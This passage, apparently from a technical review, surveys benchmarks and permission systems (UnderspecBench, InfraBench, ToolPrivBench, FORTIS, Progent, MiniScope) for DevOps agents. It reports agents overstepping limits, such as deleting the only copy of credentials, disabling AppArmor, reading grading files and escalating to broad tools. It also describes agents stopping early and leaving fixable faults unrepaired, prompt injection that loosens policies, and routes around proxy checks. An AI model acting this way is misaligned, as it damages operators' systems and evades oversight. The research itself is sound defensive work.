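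Ji and colleagues found that agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. They suggest that a missing target raises an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while vague intent gives the agent less to ask about. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose to 63.1% at the third level of intent, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest.

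Other tests also find that agents ask too little. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. On a live server, an agent could have changed several things by then. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call when they should have asked for them.

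Ji and colleagues recommend agent software with a built-in way to ask the user questions. They suspect this feature is why Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. But their results give little reason to expect that it reduces mistakes. The model crossed a boundary in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and it succeeded safely in 15.5% of runs in Codex and 25.3% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and stops without a question, rather than bad guesses.

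*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured unrequested actions on harmless tasks, offers better evidence for software that pauses. In one of its 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials. Across all scenarios, agents in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4–27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenHands also differs from the other three in other ways, so its pauses may not explain the whole gap.

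Qu and colleagues also tested prompts that state what the agent may do. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios with that statement, compared with a rate of 17.1% without it. Clear limits in a prompt are therefore worth writing, even though the agent can still break them.

### Bounded objects and shared infrastructure

Some DevOps tasks change a bounded object, such as one branch, one issue or one build folder. If an agent misreads the request, any damage is normally limited to that object. Other tasks change shared infrastructure, meaning a mechanism that governs many systems at once, such as traffic routing, alerting, resource quotas or log retention.

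Suppose an engineer asks an agent to silence a noisy disk-space alert in the development environment. In many alerting systems, a silence is a rule that hides every alert whose labels match it. If the agent's rule matches the alert's name but leaves out the environment, it hides the development alert as requested but also hides the same alert in production, so nobody will be alerted when a production disk fills up.

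Ji and colleagues sort their tasks into nine groups by what the agent has to change. In the seven groups with bounded objects, over-broad actions occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. The figure was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and observability (the systems that collect logs and measurements). Safe successes were less common in these two groups, at 16.6% and 12.6%.

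Agents also acted more often on shared infrastructure. A run cannot be both a safe success and an over-broad action, so adding the two rates gives a minimum for how often the agents acted. That minimum is 76.4% for deployment and 89.8% for infrastructure, compared with about 65% over all tasks. More frequent action does not explain the whole difference. Even if the agents had acted in every infrastructure run, 77.2% of those actions would have been over-broad, well above the figure of about 55% for all tasks.

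The infrastructure figure comes from few tasks, probably seven. Ji and colleagues list seven in one place and mention three in another, but with seven, the sizes of the nine groups add up to 69. Ji and colleagues also explained the difference between the groups after seeing the results. Tasks that edit a project's list of required software packages are supposedly bounded, but their over-broad rate was more than twice that of tasks that edit issues and project boards.

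Ji and colleagues conclude that full autonomy is reasonable for bounded objects. That goes too far, because a bounded object can be very valuable. The single volume that the agent deleted at PocketOS held all the company's data. An agent should work unsupervised only where its mistakes would be both limited in scope and reversible.

### Small models and simulated tools

The test used small or older models, which may guess more than current ones. It also ran on simplified systems, where agents used real versions of light tools such as git but imitations of heavier ones, including Kubernetes' command-line tool. The two groups with the worst results probably relied most on imitations.

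Real workplaces also have clues that the containers lacked, such as recent messages or a colleague's notes about which service is failing. An agent with such clues might do better than Ji and colleagues' rates suggest, although they call those rates a "lower-bound stress test".

The strict scoring may count some reasonable actions as mistakes, because each task has one accepted answer and people can disagree about the narrowest way to do a job. This might account for part of the 31.4% of actions that were over-broad even with a precise target, although the intent was often vague in those runs.

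Nobody appears to have rerun UnderspecBench on stronger models. The closest later test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four kinds of agent software. It used 48 tasks, mostly command-line and office work, and made the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or absent. The 20,160 runs included fully specified versions of the tasks for comparison.

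When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the rules were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points. The agents finished the job but broke restrictions that the prompt had left out or blurred. Blaming an agent for breaking a rule it wasn't told about is somewhat unfair, and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. But real agents face the same situation whenever an engineer forgets to mention a restriction.

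Huang and colleagues also estimated that if the agents' questions were answered in full, the agents would finish more tasks but most of the rule-breaking would remain. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists, so newer models and better questions are unlikely to solve this part of the problem. A credential can enforce a rule even when the agent doesn't know the rule.

### What InfraBench found with stated repair tasks

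*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported far fewer dangerous actions. Its agents received 12 repair jobs, such as restoring power to a server, removing a dead machine from a database cluster, or fixing a damaged storage array. The instructions stated the operation to perform. The agents had root access, typically 30 minutes, and no human supervision. The study tested 18 pairings of model and software, including recent models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and gave each pairing three attempts at every job.

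Logs survive for 515 of the 648 attempts and contain 16,511 commands. A language model reviewed the commands for dangerous actions, and the published findings flag 27 of them, or 0.16%. Twenty-two of these involved the test itself, mostly agents looking through the grading files. Three destroyed data, including the live copy of a database on one machine. The other two switched off AppArmor, which restricts what Linux programs can do, across a group of servers because one of its rules was blocking the task.

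The review was too incomplete to show that a clear instruction makes an agent safe. Gao and colleagues kept the flagged commands but no full record of those reviewed and cleared, so an unflagged command may never have been checked. Some pairings left almost no logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had logs for three of its 36 attempts. The percentages from the two benchmarks also aren't directly comparable, because InfraBench counts commands and UnderspecBench counts whole runs, which can contain dozens of commands.

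InfraBench's other results suggest that the flags missed some damage. In one job, the agent had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes until the database merges them into its main file. Opening the database first could erase the evidence needed for the repair. Thirteen of the 18 pairings made this kind of mistake in at least one attempt, although the flagged deletions came from only two pairings. The review may not have flagged it because opening a database looks like harmless diagnosis.

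The agents also left work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, such as closing the incident record. The cleanup checks came from just two jobs.

### Naming the target in the grant

Ji and colleagues advise engineers to name the exact resource in the prompt. This costs almost nothing, and their results support it. The same name should also go into the agent's permissions, because a wrong guess then produces an error and changes nothing. For the restart task, an administrator could create this role in Kubernetes:

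```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: dev
  name: restart-checkout-api
rules:
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    resources: ["deployments"]
    resourceNames: ["checkout-api"]
    verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

An agent whose account has only this role can read and change one deployment in one namespace. If it tries to change another deployment because it misinterprets "the old one" or finds a deployment with the same name in production, Kubernetes rejects the request. The agent or its software can then report the error to the engineer, who has to say which deployment they meant.

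The role still allows more than the task needs, because Kubernetes has no separate permission for restarts. An agent that can restart checkout-api can also change the version it runs. Someone also has to know the target before writing the role, so a fault like the slow checkout has to be diagnosed first.

Shared infrastructure needs separate treatment because permissions often can't be limited to a specific target. Permission to create silences usually covers every alert, and permission to edit a routing file covers every route in it. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system could block dangerous calls as a last defence. That works well for blocking file deletions on the agent's own machine, but changes to a remote cluster are sent as encrypted requests, which are much harder to recognise.

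An operator can instead give the agent an ordinary credential that can't write to shared systems. For routine changes, the agent can call a small program that, like the repair script for sudo, accepts only safe values. A program for silencing alerts could add the development label and set an expiry time, whatever the agent sent. For anything else, the agent can draft the change, and a person can check which systems it affects before applying it.

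## ToolPrivBench and FORTIS: whether agents choose the lowest sufficient privilege

A Kubernetes role that names one deployment protects the others only if the agent has no other way to reach them. It often has one, because somebody kept a broader credential for emergencies or neglected to remove it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several clouds in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. People rarely use most of their excess access, but how safe it is to leave some with an agent depends on whether the agent will use a narrow permission when it also holds a broad one.

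### Six tools that can all do the job

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models choose the lowest sufficient privilege, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark published in June. It has 544 scenarios from eight fields, including databases and infrastructure. Each gives the agent a task, three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six tools can complete the task alone. A broad tool might use administrator rights, skip a validation step or change more systems than the task requires. The descriptions explain what each tool does but don't rank the tools by privilege.

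The agent has up to five turns. The tools are simulated, and the first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeds. Broad tools work on the first call.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to raise an inventory service's API rate limit in staging from 100 to 500, because load tests keep hitting it. The narrow tools patch the staging deployment, change one staging variable, or submit and merge a configuration change. The broad tools include an administrator override that skips validation and a tool that edits settings for the whole cluster. The agent's run could go in several ways:

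| Calls in order | Over-privileged by the benchmark's measure? |
|---|---|
| Patch (error), patch again (success) | No |
| Patch (error), override (success) | Yes, two narrow tools are untried |
| Patch (error), variable (error), configuration change (error), override (success) | No, every narrow tool has had one try |
| Override (success) | Yes, all three narrow tools are untried |

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called the override immediately.

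The measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one. It does not count cases where the agent tries each narrow tool once and then uses a broad tool, even though retrying any of the narrow tools would have worked.

### How failures change the choice

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. On infrastructure tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 46.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 7.1%. There are only 56 such tasks, so Claude's rate amounts to four tasks.

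Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful operations look legitimate. But the field seems to have only a small effect. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all the scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, the average rate was 30% for infrastructure and 27% overall.

Tool errors matter much more. GPT-5.2 called a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. In the rerun's control, where every tool worked on the first call, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the narrow tools failed on their first call. The control included only the three smallest models, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, used broad tools equally often with and without errors.

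The 70.4% counts every use of a broad tool, including those the original measure leaves out. Including them greatly changes the results for some larger models. The table gives percentages of scenarios from the rerun. Its last two columns show the effect of combining a least-privilege instruction with a privilege label on each tool.

| Model | Broad tool while a narrow one was untried | Broad tool at any point | Broad tool at any point, with instruction and labels | Finished with narrow tools only, before → with both |
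|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |

Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three narrow tools once and then used a broad one, although it looks fairly restrained by the original measure.

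Rates for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 31.8% in the original test and 18.6% in the rerun, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, perhaps because the teams ran the models differently.

### Whether switching tools after an error is reasonable

An engineer whose first command times out will often try another, and few people would call that overreach. During an outage, a tool with broad access that works now may also be more useful than one with narrow access that might work in a few minutes.

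ToolPrivBench lets an agent switch freely between narrow tools. Yang and colleagues also checked that the narrow tools were sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 judged every tool from its description, and both had to agree that it could complete the task. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed each scenario, and a third settled disagreements. The errors never concern permissions, so they give the agent no reason to think it needs more authority, and some of the messages include a request to retry.

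These checks show that a narrow tool could do the job once it was working. The agent cannot know when that will be, and a broader tool is easier to justify after three different tools have failed. But the choice depends on how much damage the outage is doing and what the checks skipped by the broader tool are for, and the person responsible for the service usually knows both better than the agent.

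In most scenarios of the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each narrow tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often saying it had deliberately avoided the broader tools. This kept its use of broad tools low, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. At night, such an agent would leave unrepaired a fault that one more attempt could have fixed.

Other evidence suggests that temporary errors don't always lead to overreach. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight models as coding agents, and none made an unsafe request after recoverable faults, in 204 runs each. When the obstacle was persistent, Gemini Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18% of runs, and the other seven models did so in fewer than 5%.

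ToolPrivBench may produce higher rates because it gives the agent a working broad tool. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their delegated work only when their listed actions included a way to do so. Removing broad tools from the list is therefore worthwhile, although an agent may still find a broad credential elsewhere, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### FORTIS: broad tools that are easier to use

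*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) studies a similar choice when no errors occur. The benchmark concerns skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do one type of job and what it may access. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, from viewing information to bulk administration, and the models do not see these levels.

In 600 requests, ten models each had to choose one skill from a list of 20. In another 1,543, they received a skill's full document and chose tools from a list of about 60. The requests covered email, online shopping and files, but not server administration. Each model answered each request once, and none of its choices were executed.

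The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices. These figures include empty and unreadable answers, which are not overreach. Not counting those answers, the models chose too broad a skill in 30.5–52.7% of requests and tools beyond the reference answer in 43.8–61.2%.

Models failed more often when the broader tool was easier to call, at rates of 75.0–97.8% compared with 4.5–50.9% for straightforward requests. To count unread emails, for example, a model could use a narrow tool that needs the account and folder, or a summary of the whole mailbox that needs no details. Operations tools can differ in the same way, since a command that restarts one service needs its name and a command that restarts everything may not.

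FORTIS checks less carefully than ToolPrivBench whether the narrow tool is sufficient. In one example, the user asks for a high-priority email, but the permitted tool has no priority setting. The model picks a broader tool that has one, and Li and colleagues count this as over-privileged. They also count any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even one with low privilege. No model matched the reference tools on more than 2.2% of the shopping requests, so some of those reference answers may be too strict.

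Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the eleven models on ToolPrivBench, at 2.6%, but overstepped in 56.0% of FORTIS's tool choices. Even allowing for the strict scoring, an operator should not assume that restraint in one test carries over to another. In both benchmarks, agents exceeded the necessary privilege without an attacker misleading them, and did so more when the broader option was easier, either because the narrow tool had failed or because it needed more details. Stating a limit in text did not ensure that models kept to it in either benchmark.

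### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues added an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before using a broader tool. They tested it on three small Qwen models and found that it helped less as failures accumulated.

The rerun gives a more favourable result. The instruction lowered Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the original measure from 38.4% to 9.9%. Labels stating each tool's type of access and rating its privilege from 1 to 10 lowered it to 19.1%. Using both lowered it to 2.9%. On most models, labels alone mainly made the agent try every narrow tool before using a broad one anyway. The instruction more often led it to retry and finish the job. But retrying always works in ToolPrivBench, so the instruction may help less when a real service stays down.

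Yang and colleagues also trained the three small models to prefer narrow tools. The models first learned from worked examples, then through reinforcement learning, in which they gained 1 point for finishing with narrow tools and lost 1 point for using a broad tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three reached 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool choice changed little. The training scenarios used the same pattern of one error followed by success, so the models may partly have learned that pattern.

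In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu found that such training transfers poorly. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,500 of their own tasks, which raised the share of tasks it completed safely on their own test from 64% to 98%. Its over-privileged rate on ToolPrivBench only fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. After they trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, that rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction. The additional training made almost no difference on FORTIS.

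Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method of such training to two small models. Both became much less likely to do harm, but the share of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

### Results on newer models

Stronger models have come out since June, but nobody appears to have published ToolPrivBench results for them, and the October rerun included none of them. The closest evidence comes from tests with different designs.

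*Permitted but Unauthorized*, which included Claude and GPT-6 models, reports that some newer models decline to exceed their delegated work, but unreliably and for reasons other than the limits of the delegation. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models carried out security tests within a stated scope. When the only route to the goal lay outside that scope, they took it in an estimated 13–66% of runs, depending on the model. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they stayed in scope, so an operator cannot infer restraint from capability.

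### A broad credential kept for emergencies

An agent that holds a broad credential "for emergencies" is most likely to use it when something fails, and a retry may be enough to fix the failure. Real emergencies produce many such errors, because an overloaded system rejects some requests and accepts others.

It is safer to keep the broad credential out of the agent's reach and have a person issue a short-lived one when the narrow tools are not enough. The drawback is delay, so a company that wants repairs at night needs someone on call or a narrow repair tool prepared in advance.

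Operators can also reduce how often the agent faces this choice. After a temporary error, the software that runs the agent's commands could wait and retry a narrow-privilege call that is safe to repeat, and report the error to the model only if several attempts fail. Commands that might already have taken effect need more care, because repeating them could make the change twice.

Anyone who widens an agent's access because of its good record should check whether that record includes times when its tools failed. In the rerun, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a broad tool in 6.1% of scenarios when everything worked and in 87.7% when each narrow tool failed once. Deliberately causing temporary errors in staging could have revealed this, but a few error-free weeks in production would not have.

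## Progent and MiniScope: permissions worked out for each task

The Kubernetes role for restarting checkout-api suits a single task. An operations agent gets many tasks, and an administrator who sets its role in advance has to include every permission those tasks might need. If the agent restarts a service in staging on Monday and clears a full disk in production on Tuesday, its role must cover both, so it can already delete files in production on Monday. Progent and MiniScope, two research systems from 2025, instead work out the permissions when a request arrives.

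Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five levels at which a system can restrict an agent. The right-hand column shows each level applied to the request "restart the checkout service in staging".

| Level | What it limits | For the staging restart |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent has | A restart tool, but no deletion tool |
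| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | No more restarts once the service is healthy |
| Argument | The values in the call | Only checkout, and only in staging |
| Data | How much of the output the model sees | The last 50 log lines, without passwords |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that reads the log cannot restart anything |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers commonly use to build agents. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but they do not authorise each call based on its actual arguments.

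### Progent: a model writes the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy checker between an agent and its tools. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task, based on the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

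Suppose the agent has tools for reading a service's status, restarting it, deleting it and reading its log. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, the policy for the staging restart could be:

```text
allow get_status when { env == "staging" and service == "checkout" }
allow restart    when { env == "staging" and service == "checkout" }
```

If the agent tries to restart the production service, Progent blocks the call and returns an error with the reason. By default, the error also includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it could also encourage an agent to look for a way around the policy.

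Now suppose the service keeps crashing after the restart, and the agent needs its log. After each tool call, the model that writes the policy decides whether the rules may need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's output, which could contain planted instructions. If it decides that they may, it reads the output and proposes a new policy, which here would add one line:

```text
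allow read_log   when { env == "staging" and service == "checkout" }
```

A solver, a program that can prove whether logical conditions hold, then compares the two policies. The change takes effect automatically only when the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Here the new policy allows a log call that the old one refused, so it needs approval. Replacing "staging" with "production" in a rule would also need approval, even though it wouldn't make the policy longer. The operator can have a person decide, or set Progent to approve or deny such requests automatically.

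*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warns that Progent's updates might loosen its limits when a tool returns malicious text. The solver in Progent's May 2026 version would catch a planted log line that led the model to propose a production restart, but the restart would still go ahead if a reviewer approved the proposal.

### MiniScope: a calculation over existing scopes

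*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions from the agent's plan instead of letting a model choose them. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope has a table, taken from each service's documentation, of which OAuth scopes allow which API methods. It uses the table to find the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight depends on how many methods it allows.

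MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse, or allow it once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks each call against the approved scopes before adding the credential and forwarding the call.

The calculation is necessary because services often offer several scopes for the same method. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorize 24 of the 37 methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether only one set of scopes allows the fewest methods. Counting methods is also a crude measure of danger, because a method that deletes a service counts the same as one that reads its status.

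For the staging restart, suppose the company's deployment service has three scopes:

```text
services.operate: get_status, restart
services.admin:   get_status, restart, edit, delete
logs.read:        read_log
```

The plan contains a status check and a restart, so MiniScope asks the user for services.operate, which allows only those two methods, rather than services.admin, which allows four. The two systems would then treat the agent's calls as follows:

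| Call | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| Restart checkout in staging | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restart checkout in production | Refused | Allowed |
| Restart payments in staging | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete checkout in staging | Refused | Refused |
| Read checkout's log in staging | Refused until someone approves the new rule | Refused until the user grants logs.read |

When the agent needs the log, it submits a new plan. MiniScope keeps the scope it has already granted and works out the addition that gives the least extra access. Once the user approves logs.read, the agent can read the log of every service, including those in production.

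MiniScope allows the production restart because it does not check arguments. Zhu and colleagues suggest argument checks as an extension, but they made permissions coarse on purpose because they expect users to approve detailed requests without reading them. That may be a fair compromise for a personal email account. In DevOps work, a staging command often differs from a production command only in its arguments, so an operator who used MiniScope would have to give the agent a credential, ideally short-lived, that works only in staging.

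### Where the check takes place

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such checks. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent can bypass it more easily than a check close to the resource. The check close to the resource, however, may have no information about the request beyond which credential was used. For example, Kubernetes can refuse a restart in production, but it has no record of whether the engineer asked for one.

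Progent and MiniScope sit between an agent and the system it uses, so the agent can bypass either if it has another route to that system. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy does not intercept calls to tools built into the agent. A coding agent's terminal is often built in, so an agent that found a credential on the disk could use it in the terminal without Progent checking the command. Developers can avoid this by building Progent into the agent.

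### What the evaluations measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. A policy written at the start and never changed reduced this to 2.5%. Updating the policy reduced it to 1.0%, even though every request to widen the policy was approved automatically. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%.

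Some newer models already resist these attacks fairly well, so Progent helps them less. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Both benchmarks test general tool use, and they measure only defence against an attacker. Nobody attacked the agents at PocketOS or Replit. The results therefore do not measure how often Progent would stop an agent that misreads an honest request.

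Zhu and colleagues generated synthetic requests for ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Google's cloud storage, and compared MiniScope's choice of scopes with the choices of language models that saw the same plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. Most mismatches were scopes that were too broad. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The study did not include an attack benchmark.

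A check of real connectors for ChatGPT and Claude also found six with broader permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions allowed it to change and delete emails. It could call 50 methods but needed only 32.

### How a policy can become too wide

If the engineer had written only "restart the checkout service", the model that writes Progent's policy would have to guess the environment, as the agents in UnderspecBench did. If it wrongly guessed production, Progent would enforce a policy for the wrong environment. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce policies wider than the task needs. The engineer could catch the mistake by reading the policy first, which is easy when it is only two lines long.

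MiniScope has a similar weakness, because it finds the smallest permissions for the agent's plan, whether or not the plan fits the request. If the agent plans to delete and recreate the service, as Kiro reportedly did, services.admin becomes the smallest sufficient scope. The user would at least see a request for administrator access to do a restart, which should look suspicious.

Both systems also assume that the user's request can be trusted. This is reasonable when an engineer types it, but an agent that works at night may take its request from an alert or a customer's ticket, and an outsider can influence the text of either. If a ticket includes a request for a restart "in all environments", the policy could cover production before the agent makes its first call.

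Progent lets an operator limit the damage with fixed rules that override the generated ones. A fixed rule that forbids changes in production applies whatever policy the model writes. Fixed rules that allow something need more care, because the generated policy cannot narrow them. If an operator permanently allows all read-only tools, the agent can read a configuration file that contains a password during any task.

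Authority can also grow when an agent delegates work. *Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, it proposes how much of its own authority to pass on, and the sub-agent cannot exceed the task's limit.

That works within one task, but agents with separate tasks can also affect one another. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis records the link when the resources they can reach are far enough apart in the company's systems to meet a threshold the company sets. For example, an agent limited to staging might edit a configuration file that a second agent reads when it deploys to production. Each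 agent's policy would look correct on its own. The theory is a way to find such pairs at the design stage, but nobody has tested it on real agents.

### False refusals and the burden on users

A narrow policy can also block work the task needs. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of these systems should report false refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Neither Progent's nor MiniScope's evaluation includes a false-refusal rate.

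Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. This is encouraging, but an agent that is wrongly refused and finds another way still counts as successful. They had also permanently allowed common read-only tools on AgentDojo, so most information-gathering could not be refused. Many of the benchmark's requests also state a clear goal, unlike the request about the slow checkout.

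The best evidence on false refusals is still Noyan's test, in which the models sometimes withheld a permission that a task needed. MiniScope avoids this problem for the calls in the plan, since its scopes always cover them. The models that Zhu and colleagues compared it with sometimes chose too little access, particularly for Outlook, where the scope names are misleading. For example, Mail.ReadWrite does not include everything in Mail.Read, though a model could easily assume that it does.

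On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates widened the agent's permissions and needed approval. This is a share of updates, so it doesn't show how often a person would be interrupted per task. The share would probably be higher for a diagnosis, where each finding can lead to a system that wasn't named in the request.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how the simulated user answered. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, but the agent would then permanently hold the permissions for every kind of task it had done, much like the broad fixed role MiniScope was meant to replace. The simulation involved no real people, so it did not measure how carefully users would read the prompts.

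### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the October 2026 paper by Parkinson and colleagues, proposes a way to widen permissions during a task without asking a person each time. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. It can add more from an "envelope" that its owner has approved in advance, and each addition expires automatically. A "ceiling" forbids certain operations and combinations outright.

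For the staging restart, the owner could put permission to read staging logs in the baseline and permission to restart staging services in the envelope. The agent could then read the logs at any time and get the restart permission for a few minutes. The owner could use the ceiling to forbid every change in production.

Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

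where the sum covers all the permissions the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as Willison's lethal trifecta. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. An element still counts after the permission that introduced it has expired, because the agent may remember what it read.

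In the paper's example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. Read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together use 12, because their total weight is 4 and the session then has two of the three elements. The agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then gives both back, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

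The agent sees these prices before it chooses a tool, which is the main difference from Progent. We don't know whether agents would respond to them, because the example is a simulation and Parkinson and colleagues wrote the behaviour in it. The closest evidence is not encouraging. When they reran ToolPrivBench, privilege labels alone mostly just delayed the use of broad tools.

The limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation. In a second simulation, a hijacked agent asks for one private repository after another and tries to publish their contents. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the owner receives a single request for the other 22. The ceiling blocks publication regardless of the remaining budget.

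Deducting from a budget by the minute does little to prevent an action that takes a second. Ten seconds of administrator access is enough time to delete a database, but with the paper's weights and s = 1.5, it would use only about 2 units of a 600-unit budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. The design also works only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the system that keeps the budget.

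The system also proposes changes to the baseline. It suggests that the owner make a permission permanent if the agent has borrowed it in most of its recent tasks, and remove permissions the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues caution that frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission, not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently. An owner deciding whether to let the agent restart staging services at any time would also want to know how its earlier restarts turned out, which isn't recorded in a count of how often it borrowed the permission.

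## Operations agents from Microsoft and Amazon: read first, then propose, then write

A company can also widen an agent's access over weeks or months, letting it first read, then propose changes, then make them, as its record justifies. This approach, called staged trust, suits two commercial products that investigate faults in a company's cloud systems and suggest or make repairs: Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.) MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Amazon introduced a successor to DevOps Agent, AWS Ops Agent, in December 2026. AWS's documentation now uses the new name.

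### What each agent can do

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Reads, and changes nothing in Azure without approval | Reads, with changes switched off |
| What it can change once allowed | Anything its Azure roles permit | Operations on a list that AWS maintains, with no deletions |
| How it gets extra access | Uses an administrator's permissions for one operation | Receives temporary credentials for one operation |
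| Who approves | An administrator of the agent | An operator |
| Mode without approval | Autonomous | None for AWS accounts, as of August 2026 |

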